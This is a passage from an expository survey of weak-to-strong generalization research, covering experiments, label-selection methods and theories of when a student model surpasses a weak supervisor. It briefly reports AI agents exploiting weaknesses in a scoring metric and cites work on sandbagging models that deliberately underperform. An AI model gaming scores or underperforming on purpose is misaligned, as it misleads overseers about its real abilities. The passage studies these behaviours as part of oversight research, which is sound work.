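An experiment with images partly addresses the second concern. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that labeled 56.6% of test images correctly. The students were classifiers built on DINO models, which had learned from images without any labels. The better student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on ground truth, a PGR of 0.42. So a weak supervisor can bring out knowledge that the student acquired without seeing anyone do the task. But people can easily name objects in photographs,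 and the experiment involves no knowledge beyond theirs.

### Smaller open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with public models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. On four of the 25 datasets, every model was almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

EleutherAI then tried to improve on ordinary training, mostly without success. The confidence loss did better than cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but chance alone would produce an average gain at least as large about 13% of the time. This is consistent with Burns and colleagues' charts, which show little benefit for models of roughly these sizes. Letting the trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself did not help consistently. Discarding the 10% of labels that looked most suspicious given the student's internal representations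 did not help consistently either, even when the filter came directly from the literature on noisy labels.

As EleutherAI suggests of its datasets, ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about the task. Results on another task, with a supervisor of the same size, show that this isn't true in general.

### Letting AI agents search for methods

In early 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The task was again to choose the better of two chatbot answers, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies worked in parallel, shared their findings on a forum and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. After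 five days, or 800 hours of combined work, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The search cost about $18,000.

The agents also exploited weaknesses in the scoring, so results on other tasks are better evidence than the 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 on judging code. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

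One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, is close to a textbook treatment of noisy labels. It works as follows:

1. Before any training, the strong model compares each pair of answers under several differently worded prompts and in both orders. Its average preference gives a first estimate of the probability that answer A is better.
2. The method estimates two rates for the supervisor: how often it chooses A when A is better, and how often it chooses A when B is better. Both rates vary from item to item. They depend on the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how steady that preference is across prompts, and whether the two models agree.
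3. Bayes' rule combines the strong model's estimate with the supervisor's label.
4. The student trains on the resulting probabilities. Its new predictions then help to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates and the probabilities, and the cycle runs once more.

Suppose the strong model gives A a 30% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses A. If the supervisor chooses A in 80% of such cases when A is better and in 40% when it is worse, the new probability is

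(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52, or 46%.

With a more reliable supervisor, whose rates are 90% and 10%, the probability would be 79%. If the two rates were equal, the label would carry no information and the probability would stay at 30%.

The two rates make up an instance-dependent confusion matrix, and alternating between estimating the truth and estimating the supervisor is the EM algorithm that Dawid and Skene used. Raykar and colleagues had already combined it with classifier training in 2010. The agents' version is looser because it predicts the supervisor's label partly from whether that label agrees with the strong model, which one can't know before seeing the label.

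A single label per item is not enough to identify errors of this kind, as the earlier results on identifiability show, so the method uses the strong model as a second labeller. It therefore relies on the strong model making useful predictions and making different mistakes from the supervisor. If both models are biased toward long answers, the method will count their agreement as evidence that the longer answer is better.

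Another of the agents' methods relied even more on the student and reached 0.93. It searched inside the strong model for a signal that takes opposite values for contradictory statements, and used the supervisor's labels to decide which end of that signal meant "better". It then trained the student on examples chosen mainly because the signal and the labels agreed. The final step used no labels and trained the student to give confident answers that stayed the same when the two options were swapped.

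Wen and colleagues then tried the EM method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. (Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' "most effective method", but the technical post identifies it as the one that scored 0.78.) The untrained model only weakly favored one answer over another in this dataset. When the model's estimate is close to 50%, the result of Bayes' rule depends almost entirely on the supervisor's label, so the method can't correct a wrong label. Wen and colleagues suspect that they prompted the model poorly, since it had to reply with a single letter and could not reason first. They tried only one method in production, so the result doesn't rule out the others. But it shows that a large gain on one preference dataset can disappear on another.

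### Choosing which labels to use

The confidence loss applies the same α to every item. Deciding for each item whether to trust the supervisor's label might work better.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, using ARC, a separate set of science questions with ground-truth answers. When the predicted probability is at least 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

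They tested the method on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and questions about everyday situations (CosmosQA). With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, the PGRs were:

| Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Learning to predict what it knows, but always using the supervisor's labels | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
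| Full method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The third row is a control in which the student received the same extra ground truth from ARC but did not use it to choose between labels. The extra correct data, rather than the choice of labels, therefore accounts for about three quarters of the method's improvement over ordinary training on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. With GPT-2 as a weaker supervisor, the full method was again the best on all three tasks, while the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its supervisor on BoolQ.

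The student's estimates of which questions it can answer also have to carry over to new subjects. Lang and colleagues measure this by the probability that the student gives a higher score to a question it can answer than to one it can't, so guessing would give 50%. After training on ARC, the probability was 89% on SciQ but only 48% on school mathematics problems. Lang and colleagues see promising generalization across tasks and levels of difficulty, but the mathematics result is no better than guessing, and people would need the method for harder subjects like mathematics.

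*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) selects labels using the supervisor's internal state instead. A small network uses that state, taken as the supervisor finishes an answer, to predict whether the answer is correct. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest scores. The network needs labelled examples, but these can come from a different dataset in the same format. In the general knowledge tests, it trained on one set of multiple-choice questions and then selected labels for five others, and 98% of the labels it kept were correct.

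Some of the results match training on ground truth. But Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery", which measures progress from the *untrained student*, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor. The difference is large when the student starts out much better than its supervisor. In one test, the supervisor got 52.6% of the general knowledge questions right, and the student was Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters:

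| What the student trained on | Accuracy | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.4% | 0.78 | 0 |
| Randomly selected weak labels | 86.0% | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Weak labels with the highest trust scores | 87.1% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Ground truth | 87.0% | 1 | 1 |

The student had a PGR of 0.78 before it was trained on its supervisor's labels. Training on unfiltered labels raised this to 0.97, so filtering added only about one percentage point of accuracy. Filtering helped another student, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2, much more. A random sample of weak labels raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 74.7%, while filtered labels raised it to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with ground-truth labels.

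On chess puzzles, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 44.1% after training on filtered labels and 39.9% after training on ground truth. The gain came mainly from the filter choosing puzzles that were better to learn from. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the student still solved 43.6%. The chosen puzzles were easier on average, but difficulty doesn't explain the gain, because the student solved only 35.9% when trained on random puzzles with the same range of difficulty. The smallest OLMo2 student did almost as well with filtered labels as with ground truth, but the two larger ones did much worse with filtered labels, with the largest solving 41.5% against 54.5%.

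Trust scores became less reliable when the task changed format, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A more basic problem with human supervisors is that nobody can read an engineer's internal state as she approves a change. A developer could record how long the engineer took or how sure she said she was, but the experiments do not test whether such signals would work as well. Lang and colleagues' method examines only the student, so it does not need access to the supervisor's internal state.

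Some recent work trains the student on how the weaker model changed during training, instead of having it imitate that model. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training on mathematics problems, and taught an 8-billion-parameter student to shift its word choices in the direction that training had shifted the smaller model's. The student scored 51.8% on competition mathematics, against 48.8% for the smaller model and 46.5% for a student that imitated the smaller model directly.

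### From small models to human supervisors

A high PGR is good evidence that poor labels can be enough to make a strong model use an ability it already has. This is encouraging for the engineer's company, because her reviews may improve the model even if they are not as good as its own judgement.

A high PGR is weaker evidence that the labels improved the student, since an untrained student had a PGR of 0.78. Developers need to know how much training on their supervisors' labels would improve their existing model, or whether it would make the model worse, as it did for some of the chess students. Average accuracy can also hide the most dangerous mistakes, so *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) separately examines items on which the student is confidently wrong while the supervisor is unsure.

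The supervisors in all of these experiments were small models, whose mistakes may differ from people's. Burns and colleagues suggest checking this by having people with limited knowledge, such as eight-year-olds, supervise today's strongest models. If those models recovered as much of the gap from the children's labels as from a small model's, the first disanalogy would be less of a concern.

The methods with the highest PGRs also rely heavily on the student's existing predictions, which may reflect something other than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied related methods that use no labels for the task. They did not test weak-to-strong training, but they note that its confidence losses resemble the techniques they tested. They took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems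 and added a remark that someone agreed with one of the two, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements and similar claims were true, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

A supervisor's labels could prevent some of these failures by showing the student which distinction matters, but only if the supervisor didn't confuse the same things. Human reviewers are also inclined to approve work that someone else has endorsed, so their labels might confirm the student's mistake.

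These experiments also assume that the student is trying to do well. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that weak labels can restore the performance of models trained to deliberately underperform. However, MATS, the research programme behind the study, adds that this works only if the model can't tell training from deployment.

The largest obstacle is choosing a method without ground truth. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against ground truth many times during development, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for the final test. Wen and colleagues' agents received a PGR after every submission. Agents of this kind are now good at improving anything with a reliable score, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that they reduced ten measurable faults, including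 deception and sycophancy. But a company can't compute a PGR for a model that writes code nobody can check.

It would have to pick a method that worked on tasks with known answers and hope that the method also works on the others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that checking such a substitute requires the ability either to predict how training will generalise or to evaluate the hard task itself. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was a mild version of this problem, since both datasets consisted of preferences between chatbot answers and the researchers could measure the result on each. Without the second measurement, they would have had only a PGR of 0.78 and no sign that the method had stopped working.

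## Why a student can surpass its supervisor

A company that cannot compute a PGR for its own task needs another reason to expect a student to improve on the company's reviewers. A theory of when students improve could provide one, if the company could check that the theory's conditions hold. Researchers have proposed several such theories since 2024. They all start from the idea that training pushes the student to match its supervisor's labels, so the student can surpass the supervisor only if something keeps it from matching the wrong labels. The theories differ on what prevents this.

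### Errors that are not noise

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that existing theory on weak supervision missed the effect altogether. (This is a different Lang from the one who developed the selective method in the previous section.)

Lang and colleagues first argue that when one model labels data for another, no random process corrupts the labels, so each item's probability of error is either 0 or 1. This rules out class-conditional noise, and they doubt that even instance-dependent noise is a suitable description. Human reviewers make some random errors, but the errors caused by their blind spots are fixed in the same way.

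Their other argument concerns an earlier guarantee for programmatic weak supervision, by Fu and colleagues. In a simple case with two equally common classes and a share α of wrong labels in each, it limits the student's error on the labelled items to

4α(1 − α).

This bound, 4α(1 − α), is larger than α whenever α is below ¾. With 20% of the labels wrong, the student could be wrong 64% of the time (4 × 0.2 × 0.8), which is worse than both the labels and a coin toss. The guarantee is correct, but it doesn't explain why a student would improve on its labels.

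Whether a student improves on its supervisor also depends on how the student represents its input. Suppose a rule labels film reviews as favourable if they contain "incredible" and unfavourable if they contain "horrible". A student whose only input is which words occur can learn exactly this rule, including all its mistakes, and then has no basis for labelling reviews that contain neither word. Two particular words are harder to isolate in a pretrained model's representation of the whole text, so a student that uses this representation has to learn a broader pattern, which may be closer to the reviews' true sentiment.

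### Wrongly labelled items with correctly labelled neighbours

Lang and colleagues explain the improvement using *neighbours*, items so similar that a student will usually give them the same answer. For film reviews, they use paraphrases as neighbours.

Suppose the rule mislabels 20 of 100 favourable reviews because they mention a horrible villain or a horrible week, and each of the 20 has three correctly labelled neighbours of its own. A student that treats neighbours alike will call all four reviews in each group favourable, because that disagrees with only one label, whereas calling them unfavourable would disagree with three. The student therefore matches 80% of the labels and gets all 100 reviews right.

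The general condition is called *expansion*. Within one true class, take any sufficiently large group U of correctly labelled items, and let N(U) be the set of their neighbours. Expansion with constant c means that

P(N(U) | wrongly labelled) > c × P(U | correctly labelled).

If c is 0.8, a student that gets 90% of the correctly labelled items right and always treats neighbours alike must also get at least 72% of the wrongly labelled items right. Lang and colleagues extend the result to students that usually, but not always, treat neighbours alike.

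They also prove that the condition fails if the student can match the supervisor's labels exactly. This can happen with the engineer's password error. If she approves every change that stores passwords insecurely, the closest neighbours of a wrongly approved change are other wrongly approved changes, and a student can treat them all alike while copying her. Uzunoğlu and colleagues similarly conclude from the theoretical literature that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows them to correct these.

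Lang and colleagues tested the condition on IMDb film reviews, using the "incredible" and "horrible" rule as the supervisor. To find a correctly labelled neighbour for a wrongly labelled review, they had GPT-4 rewrite one of its sentences to include the other word. The student's errors below are the worst of five training runs:

| True class | Estimated c | Rule's error | Theory's limit on the student's error | Student's error |
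|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Favourable | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The results matched the theory, which guaranteed an improvement for one class and none for the other. But the test is small, and the estimates of c come from a heuristic, because finding the group with the lowest expansion is computationally intractable. Checking for expansion also requires true labels to identify which reviews the rule got wrong, so a company could do it only where it can already establish the truth.

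### Gain and misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to a number that is much easier to measure. *Misfit* is how far the trained student's answers are from its supervisor's. If we measure every distance as a mean squared difference, their theorem is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

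So the student improves by at least as much as it fails to fit its labels.

Suppose two code changes both deserve a score of 6, and the supervisor gives them 7 and 3. The student can't tell the changes apart, so it must give them the same score, and 5 fits the supervisor's scores best. The supervisor's mean squared error is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5 and the student's is 1, so the student gains 4. This gain equals the misfit, the mean squared difference between the student's scores and the supervisor's, which is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4.

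The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Training picks the function closest to the supervisor from all those the student can learn. The proof assumes that these functions include the truth and form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth then meet at a right angle or a wider one. The supervisor's squared distance from the truth therefore exceeds the student's by at least the misfit, which is the squared distance between student and supervisor. Convexity holds if training adjusts only a network's last layer, which is a common way to fine-tune. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, which included predicting the properties of molecules, the gain was roughly equal to the misfit.

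One can measure misfit without ground truth, but one needs ground truth to confirm that the student can match the truth. If the two changes had really deserved 7 and 3, the supervisor would have been right and the same misfit of 4 would have been the student's own error. The student also gains nothing over the supervisor if the supervisor wrongly gives both changes a 3, because the student can match those scores perfectly.

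*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) drops the convexity requirement. For cross-entropy, its analysis suggests that making the student's predictions more confident can help, which fits the success of Burns and colleagues' confidence loss.

A more pessimistic result holds when there is no misfit. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) studies a student that can represent its supervisor's biased answers exactly. Let η measure how strongly training holds the student to its original behaviour. Random errors average out, but at least 1/(1 + η)² of the supervisor's squared bias survives training, and the student also keeps at least η²/(1 + η)² of its own original squared bias. When η is 0, the student inherits all of the supervisor's bias, and when η is 1, at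 least a quarter of each squared bias remains.

Somerstep and colleagues suggest having the strong model rewrite the labels before it trains on them. They used answers from a weaker model, Falcon 7B, to try to teach GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in pirate style but wrongly named John Wayne. GPT-3.5, given other pirate answers as examples, kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman. Their theory supports this method if the desired behaviour is a mixture of things the strong model can already do.

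### Items with an easy sign and a hard one

A student may learn to catch a flaw that its supervisor lacks the knowledge to recognise. Suppose the engineer always rejects changes with missing tests but doesn't recognise insecure password storage. Some changes have both flaws, and she correctly rejects them because of the missing tests. A student that can recognise insecure storage may learn that it is a bad sign from how often it occurs in rejected changes, and then find it in changes whose tests are complete.

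Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) propose this as a general mechanism in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. They call the signs "patterns" and the share of items with both an easy and a hard pattern the *overlap density*. The supervisor has a low error rate on items with an easy pattern and a high error rate, ε, on items with only a hard pattern. The student has to learn the hard pattern from the overlapping items, so how well it learns depends on the number of those items rather than the size of the whole dataset.

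Their theorem applies expansion to these two groups. In simplified form, the student's error on the hard-only items of a class is at most

ε + D_hard − 2cε(1 − D_overlap − R).

D_hard is the share of hard-only items on which the student disagrees with the supervisor, and D_overlap is the same share for correctly labelled overlapping items. R is the share of those overlapping items on which the student doesn't treat neighbours alike. Suppose the supervisor is wrong about half of the hard-only items and the student disagrees with it on half of them, as a perfect student would. If D_overlap and R are both 5% and c is 0.9, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.81, or 19%. If c is only 0.5, the limit is 55%, which is above the supervisor's own error rate of 50%.

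Shin and colleagues look for overlapping items without using true labels. They set aside the items on which the supervisor is least confident, treating them as hard-only, then pick the remaining items that most resemble them. They tried this on 19 datasets with the same pair of models as EleutherAI. The student's accuracy generally rose with the share of overlapping items in its training data, and a student with too few of them could do worse than its supervisor.

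This method relies on the supervisor being unsure about items that lack an easy pattern. The engineer never learned that the storage method was insecure, so she would confidently approve changes that use it, and the method would miss them. Her wrong approvals also teach the student that insecure storage is acceptable. Even if the overlapping changes outnumber these, a student that looks only at the tests would match her labels perfectly. So overlapping items give the student a chance to learn the hard pattern, but something else has to keep it from relying only on the easy one.

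### Stopping before the student learns the errors

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse how a small neural network learns from data of this kind. In their main simulation, 40% of items had only easy signals, 30% only hard ones and 30% both. Each item also contained random noise, which the student could use to memorise its label. The supervisor could only guess on the hard-only items, so it was right 85.1% of the time. The outcome depended on how many of its labels the student received:

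- With 75 labels, the student memorised them all, including the wrong ones, and was about as accurate as its supervisor on new items.
- With 2,000 labels, it again memorised them all but beat the supervisor. Oh and colleagues call this "benign overfitting". The student had learned the hard signals too, and what it memorised about particular items did little harm on new ones.
- With 20,000 labels, it became almost perfect early in training, while it still disagreed with the wrong labels. With further training it learned those labels and lost its advantage.

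When data are scarce, the boundary between failure and success depends on the quantity

np²s⁴ / (σ⁴d),

where n is the number of labels, p the share of items with both signals, s the strength of the hard signals, σ the noise level and d the number of dimensions. Above a certain constant, the student learns the hard signals, and below a smaller constant it doesn't. Halving the share of items with both signals therefore quadruples the number of labels needed. Oh and colleagues prove that a student with abundant data does well early in training, but they only observed the later decline.

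They found a similar rise and fall in the student's accuracy relative to its supervisor's with altered pictures of handwritten digits. The student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. Accuracy varied by up to four points between runs, so this is weak evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

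Stopping training early works if the student learns the truth faster than it learns the supervisor's errors. In a simple model of training, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of a pattern after time t, where ψ is larger for patterns that account for more of the variation in the network's features. Suppose ψ is 1 for the truth and 0.01 for the errors. At time 5, the student has learned 99% of the truth and 5% of the errors. By time 500, it has also learned 99% of the errors. Regularization, which penalises large weights, has a similar effect. With a standard penalty of strength 0.1, the student ends up with 91% of the truth and 9% of the errors, however long training lasts.

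Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate how much early stopping can achieve in networks where only the last layer learns. The supervisor is a narrow network trained as well as its size allows, and the student is an extremely wide one. If the target has size 1 and the supervisor's squared error is e, the student's error can't be lower than e², however well one chooses the stopping time. For targets made of a single kind of pattern, the best stopping time comes within a constant factor of this limit. (The results for the networks themselves depend on an approximation, which matches their simulations closely.)

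Splitting the supervisor's error into two parts shows where the square comes from. For a target with a single pattern and an e of 0.1, the paper's formulas attribute 0.01 of the error to understating the true pattern, which supervisors of that width do on average. The other 0.09 comes from the random features this supervisor happened to receive. Stopping the student's training early can remove nearly all of the 0.09 but none of the 0.01.

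Oliveira and Paquette find that stopping early reduces the error by at most a constant factor if part of the target is beyond the supervisor's capacity. The best time to stop also depends on the target, and if a target has several patterns, there may be no single time that suits them all. Burns and colleagues had the same difficulty in practice, since they needed ground truth to find the best stopping point.

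### Too few labels to copy the supervisor

A student can even surpass a supervisor of the same size and type, with no early stopping and no regularization. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for linear models. If the student has fewer labels than adjustable weights, many settings of the weights fit the labels perfectly, and the training rule picks the smallest. This student keeps only the part of its supervisor that the labelled items happen to reveal:

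student's weights = P × supervisor's weights,

where P is a projection that discards everything else. The labelled items are more likely to reveal the directions in which items vary most. The student improves if it discards enough of the supervisor's error to make up for the true signal it loses. If items vary equally in every direction, this can't happen.

In one simulation, the models had 400 weights and the supervisor had learned from 200 noisy labels. The student did worse than the supervisor with fewer than about 17 of its labels, and better with between about 17 and 400. With 400 or more, the student copied the supervisor exactly, so the advantage disappeared. With random noise, by contrast, more labels help the student average out the errors.

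Zeinalpour and Najafi extend the analysis to a student with more features than its supervisor. How much of the supervisor's error the student learns depends on whichever is scarcer, the student's labels or its features. For the student to surpass its supervisor, that scarcer quantity must be neither too small nor too large. If both are plentiful, the student again copies its supervisor. As evidence that the effect is not limited to linear models, they cite a 2025 finding by Busbridge and colleagues that, in language models, additional labels from a weaker model reduced the student's advantage beyond a certain point.

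### What pretraining contributes

Most of these theories describe students that know nothing about the task before they see the labels. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) model pretraining as a good starting point for a student that has to find one direction in a space with very many dimensions. They show that if the task is sufficiently hard and the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, a student starting from a random direction makes essentially no progress, even with true labels. A student that starts close enough to the true direction moves towards it despite the errors in its labels.

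Pretraining provides this start if the main pattern in the pretraining data is closely related to the task. The supervisor's bias must also be small enough. The upper bound on the student's final squared distance from the truth includes the term 2φ²/μ², where φ is the bias and μ measures how strongly the loss pulls the student towards the truth. Halving the bias cuts this term to a quarter, but more training with the same supervisor doesn't remove it.

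Yao and colleagues then tested 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models, saved throughout pretraining. They trained each version to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, using labels from a smaller model in the same family. Students built on the earliest versions failed to beat their supervisors. Students built on later versions succeeded, and then the improvement levelled off. The best predictor of success was how well a simple linear classifier could read the correct answer from the model's internal state. Pretraining loss was less informative.

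Pretraining isn't always necessary. The digit classifiers described earlier began with random weights and still became far more accurate than their labels, but their task was easy and most of the errors were random. For language models, these results support Burns and colleagues' view that the labels mainly bring out what the student already knows.

### Which conditions could hold for human supervisors

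The conditions differ in how likely they are to hold when people supervise a superhuman model, and in what it would take to check them:

| Condition | Could it hold for human supervisors and a superhuman student? | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| The student can't fit the supervisor's errors | Unlikely, since the student would probably be good at predicting people | People's labels on new items |
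| Wrongly labelled items have correctly labelled neighbours | Yes for scattered mistakes, no for a blind spot that covers a whole type of item | True labels for a sample of items |
| The truth is within the student's reach | Probably, for tasks the student understands | True labels |
| Hard signs often occur together with easy ones | Plausible for ordinary bugs, doubtful for flaws that leave no visible trace | The supervisor's confidence gives a hint, true labels a better answer |
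| The student learns the truth before the errors | Plausible if it already knows the task | True labels, to find out when to stop |

The condition in the first row is the most doubtful, and much of the theory depends on some version of it. Lang and colleagues' proof fails without it, and Charikar and colleagues' guarantee shrinks to nothing. But a student that can copy people's mistakes won't necessarily do so. If it can already represent the task well, a short round of training may teach it which task people want before it learns to predict their errors. Pretraining and early stopping are therefore the most promising explanations for a superhuman student. They also make Oliveira and Paquette's limit less relevant, because that limit applies to a student that starts from scratch and so can't supply what its supervisor lacks.

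The student can correct a reviewer's verdict only by disagreeing with it, so if it agrees with the reviewers on 99% of new changes, it can be at most one percentage point more accurate than they are. The company can check this without true labels or any of these theories. At that rate of agreement, if the reviewers are wrong about 20% of changes, the student repeats at least 95% of their mistakes, but if they are wrong about only 1%, it may correct them all. A lower rate is harder to interpret, because the student may be correcting the reviewers or making mistakes of its own. The company can find out which only by establishing the truth about some of the changes on which they disagree.

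## What still requires trusted labels

Trusted labels are most efficient when they are only needed to compare the accuracy of two sources. Suppose the student and the reviewers disagree on 10% of changes, and a security firm audits a random 100 of those. If the question is yes-or-no, exactly one side is right each time. If the student is right in 70 cases and the reviewers in 30, the student is more accurate overall by 40% of that 10%, or four percentage points, with a margin of error of about two points. A random sample of all changes would need about 1,000 audits to include as many disagreements.

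But these audits provide no information about the other 90% of changes, where both sides could be wrong. The company has to decide which supervisors should train the student and whether the trained student is right often enough to use. These decisions require different numbers of trusted labels.

### Choosing the supervisors

Dawid and Skene's method and its successors rate supervisors by their own errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, argue that the errors that matter are the ones the student absorbs. They study students that find the best fit to their labels among the functions they can represent, with error measured as a mean squared difference. For such a student,

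student's error = error after training on true labels + absorbed part of the supervisors' error.

The absorbed part is whatever the student can represent, and training filters out the rest. (With one supervisor and a truth within the student's reach, this reduces to Charikar and colleagues' relation between gain and misfit.)

Suppose one group of reviewers scores code changes with a squared error of 1, all of which the student can reproduce because it comes from a preference for long changes. A second group has a squared error of 9, but 8.9 of that depends on details that the student's representation omits, so the student reproduces only 0.1. If the two groups' errors are unrelated, the most accurate weighted average of their scores gives the first group a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1. A student trained on that average reproduces a squared error of 0.9² × 1 + 0.1² × 0.1, or about 0.81.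 The best weights for the student are almost the reverse, 1/11 and 10/11, which reduce that error to about 0.09.

The ratio between those two numbers has no upper limit. If the student absorbed only 0.001 of the second group's error, weights based on the reviewers' own accuracy would leave more than 800 times as much absorbed error as the best weights. The absolute loss would still be only about 0.81, so "arbitrarily worse" applies only to the ratio.

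Could the company find the right weights by studying the supervisors' labels and the students trained on them? Li and Cai show that it can't, using an example with two possible worlds. Every item has three features, u, z and v, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. The student can detect u and z but not v. Two supervisors give the scores

g₁ = 2u + z + v and g₂ = −2u + z − v.

The true score could be either u/2 + v or −u/2 − v. The supervisors' scores are the same in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can determine which is correct.

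A student trained on the first supervisor learns 2u + z, and one trained on the second learns −2u + z. If the first supervisor gets weight t and the second 1 − t, the student learns (4t − 2)u + z. In the first world its squared error is

(4t − 2.5)² + 1 + 1,

where one of the 1s comes from the z it wrongly includes and the other from the v it can't detect. This is lowest at t = 5/8. In the second world, 2.5 becomes 1.5 and the best t is 3/8.

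| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| First supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of a student trained only on the first supervisor | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Best weights for the two supervisors | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
| Student's error with those weights | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error with the other world's weights | 3 | 3 |

Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, and no method without trusted labels can guarantee a lower average error in both. The first two rows show that the company couldn't even tell whether a student trained on the first supervisor's labels would be better or worse than that supervisor.

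### How many labels the choice takes

If those were the only two possibilities, one accurate trusted label would settle the matter, because the true score of every item has opposite signs in the two worlds. In general there are many possibilities, but the number of labels needed remains modest. With m supervisors and n randomly chosen trusted labels, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

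V(m − 1)/n,

where V is a limit on the average squared size of a trusted label. If the labels are +1 and −1, V is 1. For nine supervisors, 800 trusted labels would then keep the expected loss below 0.01, on a scale where one completely wrong answer costs 4. The size of the student doesn't enter the formula. Li and Cai also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, unless the company knows something more about how the supervisors' labels arise.

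The company needs far fewer labels if one supervisor is clearly the best and should get all the weight than if it has to find the right blend of supervisors. In a simulation with 512 supervisors, the loss for a given number of labels was about 70 times smaller when one supervisor was clearly the best. In another simulation, the task was to decide for every supervisor whether a student would improve on it. A 90% chance of getting all the answers right required 175 labels with two unrelated supervisors and 749 with 256. When the supervisors were duplicates of one another, it required about 100 labels regardless of how many there were.

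These figures depend on the random sample covering the kinds of item that matter. If one change in 1,000 stores passwords, there is a 61% chance that 500 random audits will include no such change. Li and Cai find that the loss from a rare type of item, with share p, shrinks only in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a random sample of n items misses it. A company that suspects a particular blind spot should therefore deliberately audit changes of that kind.

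If the company had enough trusted labels, it would do better to train the student on them directly. The weak supervisors are worth keeping only if trusted labels are few compared with what the student has to learn and some combination of the supervisors captures most of the truth.

Li and Cai's theory covers linear learners with squared error. This includes training only a network's last layer, or stopping gradient descent at a time fixed in advance, but not ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model. All their experiments use synthetic data. In one experiment, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. Nobody has yet measured that correlation for human reviewers or LLM judges. The impossibility result is easier to extend to such fine-tuning, because a more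 complicated student doesn't increase the difference between the data from the two worlds.

### Testing the trained model

Suppose the company has chosen its supervisors and trained a student that is correct on 90% of changes. Auditing 400 random changes would measure this accuracy with a margin of error of about three points. Audits are expensive, so the company would like an LLM judge to do most of the auditing.

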